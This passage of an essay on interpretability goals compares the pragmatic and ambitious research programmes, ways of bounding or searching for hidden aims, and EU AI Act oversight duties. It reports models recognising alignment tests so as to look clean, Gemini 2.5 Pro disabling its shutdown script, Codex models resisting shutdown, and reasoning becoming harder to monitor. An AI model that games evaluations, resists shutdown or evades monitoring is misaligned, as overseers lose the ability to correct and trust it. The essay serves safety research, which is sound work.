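Researchers can sometimes set an upper limit on the effect of the unexplained parts without finding out how they work. Suppose that, for a dangerous request, the explained parts of a chatbot give refusing a score of 8 and answering a score of 3. If the unexplained parts can change each score by at most 2, the worst case is 6 against 5, and the chatbot still refuses. If they can change each score by 3, the worst case is 5 against 6, and the chatbot might answer.

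For this to work, the limit has to hold for every request the auditor's claim covers, not just on average, because parts that usually change the scores by 0.1 could change them by 6 when a request contains the password. The limit also has to include indirect effects, since the unexplained parts may alter what the explained ones do. Compact proofs can provide such guarantees for very small networks, but the performance they guarantee may be much lower than the network's actual performance.

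Limits outside the network are often easier to establish. If engineers give a chatbot no means of sending email, it cannot leak data by email, whatever its parts do. But they have to block every route through which data could leak, and they cannot block the chatbot's replies to its users without making it useless.

Sampling can give a weaker limit. Suppose the auditor randomly samples 1,000 of the day's 10,000 unexplained responses and finds none harmful. The auditor can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the unexplained responses are harmful, which still allows for nearly 30 that day. This assumes that the auditor can recognise a harmful response. The result is also little guide to tomorrow's responses if someone discovers the password tonight.

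### Searching for what matters

An auditor can search for one kind of mechanism, such as a hidden aim, and ignore everything else, instead of limiting the unexplained parts. Finding nothing is good evidence that no such mechanism exists only if the search would probably have found one that did.

In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent with the best tool found a model's planted behaviour in 58% of attempts. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour, and a search with this success rate never raises a false alarm. It would miss 42 of the 100, so 942 models would appear clean, and about 4.5% of those would still have the behaviour. With a success rate of 99%, only 1 of the 901 apparently clean models would have it, or about 0.1%.

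The auditor therefore needs to know how often a search finds the kind of behaviour the model might actually have. Researchers can measure this rate for behaviours they have planted, but behaviours that arose by accident may be harder to find. Researchers also have to describe what they are looking for broadly enough to include forms they have not seen before.

A search becomes much easier if every mechanism of the relevant kind has to use the same information. A hiring system cannot respond to applicants' sex if no information about it reaches the parts that produce the ranking. An engineer who could establish this would rule out the behaviour without understanding the rest of the system. Deleting the word "female" from applications would not be enough, because the name of a school or a sports team may reveal the same thing. One probe's failure to find the information would not be enough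 either, since a better probe might succeed. The engineer would still have to show that the information is absent, but only from the signals that reach the parts producing the ranking.

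## What the accounts imply for the goals of interpretability research

An engineer can sometimes rule out one fault in a network without understanding the rest of it. The amount researchers should try to understand therefore depends on their purpose. Interpretability researchers disagree about this, and two essays from the first week of December 2025 set out the main positions.

### The pragmatic programme

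Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, to go well. They advise researchers to choose a problem that matters for this goal, such as models behaving differently during tests. Researchers should then find a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem in a current model, and try the simplest methods on it first.

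Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests before release, but only because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered the model's activity away from a pattern associated with being in a test, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The team had found this pattern by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders, on which researchers had spent far more effort, did no better.

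Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude that useful work does not require deep understanding. The example supports this conclusion but also shows where more understanding would help. If the pattern were related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, steering might have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened but think researchers should check, which would require finding out what else depends on the pattern.

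The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how closely their features reproduced a network's activity and how few features were active at once. These scores improved, but nobody could say how much the improvements mattered. The team learned more by testing the features on tasks. For example, they predicted that classifiers built from these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

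A proxy task can also test understanding. Researchers in one project compared a model trained to reason step by step with the model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The researchers guessed that the original model could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. They had the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This is good evidence that the researchers understood something about what the training did.

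Proxy tasks can mislead, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss every lie told without one.

### The ambitious programme

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. The essay is the personal opinion of Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI.

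One of Gao's reasons is that it can be hard to tell from a model's behaviour which of two explanations is correct, particularly if the model may be scheming. Gao compares this with finding a fault in a program. A programmer can make the program print a few values at a time, but each experiment reveals little and the results can be misleading. By using a debugger to inspect the program as it runs, the programmer often finds that several assumptions were wrong.

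Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models. Someone who knows why a safety method works has a better idea of which changes would break it. The technician who found a setting that makes a chatbot polite is like someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works, and has no idea when the fix will fail.

Gao has no exact definition of full understanding but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. They can replace a feature's activity with what its explanation predicts, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and see whether the network performs worse. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now.

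Researchers have made progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers explained a simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention components. Each component had 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and the researchers did not try to explain the MLPs. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, and can often understand the circuit in a day. However, the team did this in new models designed to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the method will extend to existing models, but these results do not show that it does.

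### What each side says about the other

Gao argues that many pragmatic methods will certainly stop working eventually, and that their users are just hoping the methods last long enough. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept that they have given up on complete reverse-engineering, but they still aim to make AGI go well. They regard the ambitious programme as one of several bets and want to judge it by the tasks it makes possible.

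Some readers think that standard is the problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the research that survives will be whatever beat simpler methods on a task, even if other research produced more understanding. A commenter on the pragmatic essay adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, but reply that most interpretability researchers already prefer such research, so an additional researcher would probably do more good by being pragmatic.

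The best objection to the ambitious programme is in a reader's comment on Gao's essay. A person cannot hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even someone who looks up only the details needed for one question must show that nothing elsewhere in the model would change the answer. If they settle for a good but fallible argument, it is unclear why the programme should be called ambitious. Another reader replies that pragmatic methods can achieve less, because optimising a model against a warning signal tends to hide the problem the signal detects. Knowing how the model works might reveal the cause of the problem, which developers could then correct.

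The two programmes differ more in how much understanding they consider worth pursuing than in what they take understanding to be. Both test explanations by changing something inside the network and checking the result. But a single success, such as success on one proxy task, is weak evidence of understanding.

### Where the laboratories stand

Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved in the pragmatic direction. Its main focus used to be a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of models fully, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026).

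One reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real misbehaviour, including attacks by its models on outside computer systems, and publicly explain the causes. Another is that researchers may soon learn less from what models write down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes studying the inside of a model more important to the pragmatic programme, which has often relied on reading written reasoning.

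The shift shows what Anthropic considers urgent, but it is not evidence that full understanding is impossible. Other researchers have recently become more hopeful. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers thought. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. Preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that roughly 90% of the cases examined have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained.

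A neuron that seems to do unrelated things may have developed in stages. One neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single function. Researchers could also know what nearly every neuron does without knowing how the neurons work together. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds the work impressive but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

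The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

### Matching the understanding to the aim

How much researchers need to understand depends on their purpose, as does the best way to divide a network into parts. The table compares four common aims.

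| Aim | Abilities needed | Dependence relations to know | Idealisation tolerated | Is partial coverage enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting failures | Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations | Which circumstances the behaviour depends on, and whether this will change | A lot, within a known range | Yes, for particular kinds of failure |
| Repairing a fault | Diagnosing and intervening | What produces the fault, and what else the repair affects | A lot, about parts the repair does not affect | Usually, if engineers can test the result |
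| Finding a hidden aim | Thinking of explanations and testing them | How the suspected aim affects behaviour in different situations | A lot during the search, much less in the conclusion | Yes |
| Ruling out a hidden aim | Assessing an argument about the whole network | Every route by which such an aim could affect behaviour | Only with a guaranteed limit on the error | No, but some parts can stay unexplained |

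**Forecasting failures.** Speith and colleagues point out that people can learn to predict a system from its inputs and outputs without knowing any causes. But a forecaster who relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5's test results would have wrongly expected no misbehaviour, because those results depended on the model recognising the tests. To avoid this error, the forecaster needed to know about that dependence, but not about the rest of the network.

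Explanations can also be local. A mathematician asks in a comment on Gao's essay whether researchers might explain a network's behavior on each of many small sets of inputs without an explanation that covers them all. Local explanations would often be enough for forecasting, as long as the forecaster could tell which set a new input belonged to.

testingthewaters quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that interpretability might help people anticipate safety problems in models that nobody had built yet. To anticipate such problems, researchers need to know how a model's behaviour depends on its training and design. Even a complete account of one finished network would not include that information, because it would describe only what training produced.

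**Repairing a fault.** Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

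This repair took very little effort and required no knowledge of the model's internal workings. But when the research group Palisade tried the same instruction on some of OpenAI's Codex models, the models occasionally still resisted. Gao could fairly say that a repair may not work on the next model if nobody knows its mechanism. Engineers who can test the repair on each new model may not mind, but those who have to rely on it untested need to know more about why it works.

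**Finding a hidden aim.** Before anyone read Gemini's reasoning, its behaviour looked like an attempt to preserve itself, so the investigators needed to know whether it would keep resisting once the instructions were clear. Williams and colleagues also ask whether current models have the mental states that lying and deceiving require. An engineer can often fix the behaviour without answering that question, but someone who accuses a model of deception has to explain what they mean by the word.

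Researchers can use unreliable tools in a search, because a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it. The J-lens, a recent tool, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. A suspicious concept gives the researcher a hypothesis to test, and the search needs only one well-supported finding to succeed.

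A method that succeeds in an exercise can still do less well in practice. In the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, the investigators had access to a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. Nanda, Engels and colleagues observe that some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of this dataset, and doubt that these solutions would uncover a real hidden aim.

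**Ruling out a hidden aim.** This goal provides the best argument for the ambitious programme, because a claim that something is absent has to cover the whole network. It is also the goal the programme looks least likely to reach soon. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

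Nanda, Engels and colleagues suspect that networks contain a fairly clear structure, which explains most of the networks' successes, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. They accept methods that either ignore the messy part or limit its effects. Someone who wants to rule out a hidden aim in a network has to limit those effects, because the aim could be in the messy part. For the other three research goals, ignoring the messy part is often reasonable.

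Gao's current tests would not be enough either. Gao's team checks a circuit by replacing all activity outside it with averages over the model's general training text. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it on the inputs tested. The test does not show how the discarded parts would respond to a secret password absent from those inputs.

### What automated research would deliver

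Supporters of the ambitious programme hope that AI systems will do much of the work. AI agents already carry out some interpretability investigations, and Cammarata wants them to run experiments on neurons and circuits at a very large scale. Suppose they succeed and produce a correct account of every mechanism in a large model. Three different things could then be true:

- a complete account exists
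- a person can use it
- a person understands the network through it

The first does not guarantee the others, since a complete account could be far too long for anyone to read and remember.

A person could use the account by asking an AI system questions instead of reading it. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) considers methods that let people query and edit a model in ordinary language, and gives the example of a doctor using AI to help with a diagnosis. It also warns that a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what happens inside it, so researchers would still need to check the mechanisms. A doctor who gets correct answers this way can use the account, but may be no better than the clerk with the table at working out the next answer. Understanding the network through the account means being able to reason with some part of the account.

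Some goals of interpretability research require less understanding than others. Finding a model's hidden aim or repairing a fault requires only a partial account that a person can use. An engineer could try a repair that an AI system proposed and test the result without understanding the repair. But Anthropic cannot explain an incident to the public unless somebody there understands why the model acted as it did.

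Forecasting also needs an account that people can use, though a reliable forecasting system might work without any human understanding of the network. The people who rely on its forecasts still have to know when to stop trusting them, which is hard if they don't know what the forecasts depend on.

Ruling out a hidden aim comes closest to needing a complete account of the network, yet it may need the least human understanding of it. If an AI system produced a proof that covered every part of the network, people could check it with an independent program, as mathematicians do. They would still have to understand exactly what the proof established, which would be difficult because nobody has a formal definition of a hidden aim, and a proof that a network lacks one kind of mechanism would not exclude an aim that worked in some other way.

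Without such a proof, people would be relying on the testimony of the AI system that wrote the account, and that system might have a hidden aim. Honest research can also go wrong. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for chance results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns of similar mistakes with neural networks, since several popular methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

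Automation could make this much worse. If AI systems tested a million neurons for a link to deception, and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, they would report about 50,000 links even if there were none. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. AI systems could do this too, but people would need enough understanding to tell whether the alternatives were serious.

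### The understanding required by the EU AI Act

The law also requires understanding in some cases. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that rank job applicants. Providers have to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. Overseers must also be able to:

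- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Under the 2024 text, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as hiring tools, and until 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

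Article 14 fits an ability account best. A hiring manager who oversees a ranking system has to recognise what a score means, assess whether it is reasonable and intervene when it is not. These are three of the six abilities that Speith and colleagues describe. The manager also needs some ability to predict how the system will perform in order to notice when its performance is unexpected. The article does not require the manager to know about circuits or to design a similar system, and the manager can stop the system without knowing its mechanism.

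The article also resembles Linnemann and Michels's view that a model's user must know its limits. It does not fit the completeness view. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, but the final text replaced "fully" with "properly" and added "relevant". Even the original wording concerned what a system can and cannot do, not every mechanism inside it.

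Speith and colleagues criticised the phrase "sufficient understanding" when discussing a draft of Article 14, because what people need to understand depends on who they are and what they want to achieve. The final text partly meets this objection by specifying who must understand the system, listing what they must be able to do, and applying these requirements only "as appropriate and proportionate". But it does not specify how to measure whether an overseer's understanding is proper.

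A provider might try to comply by giving the hiring manager a full description of how the system works. This could backfire, as it did when people saw the full equation for apartment prices. A better test would be to give the manager some rankings, including a few that are clearly wrong, and see which ones the manager overrides.
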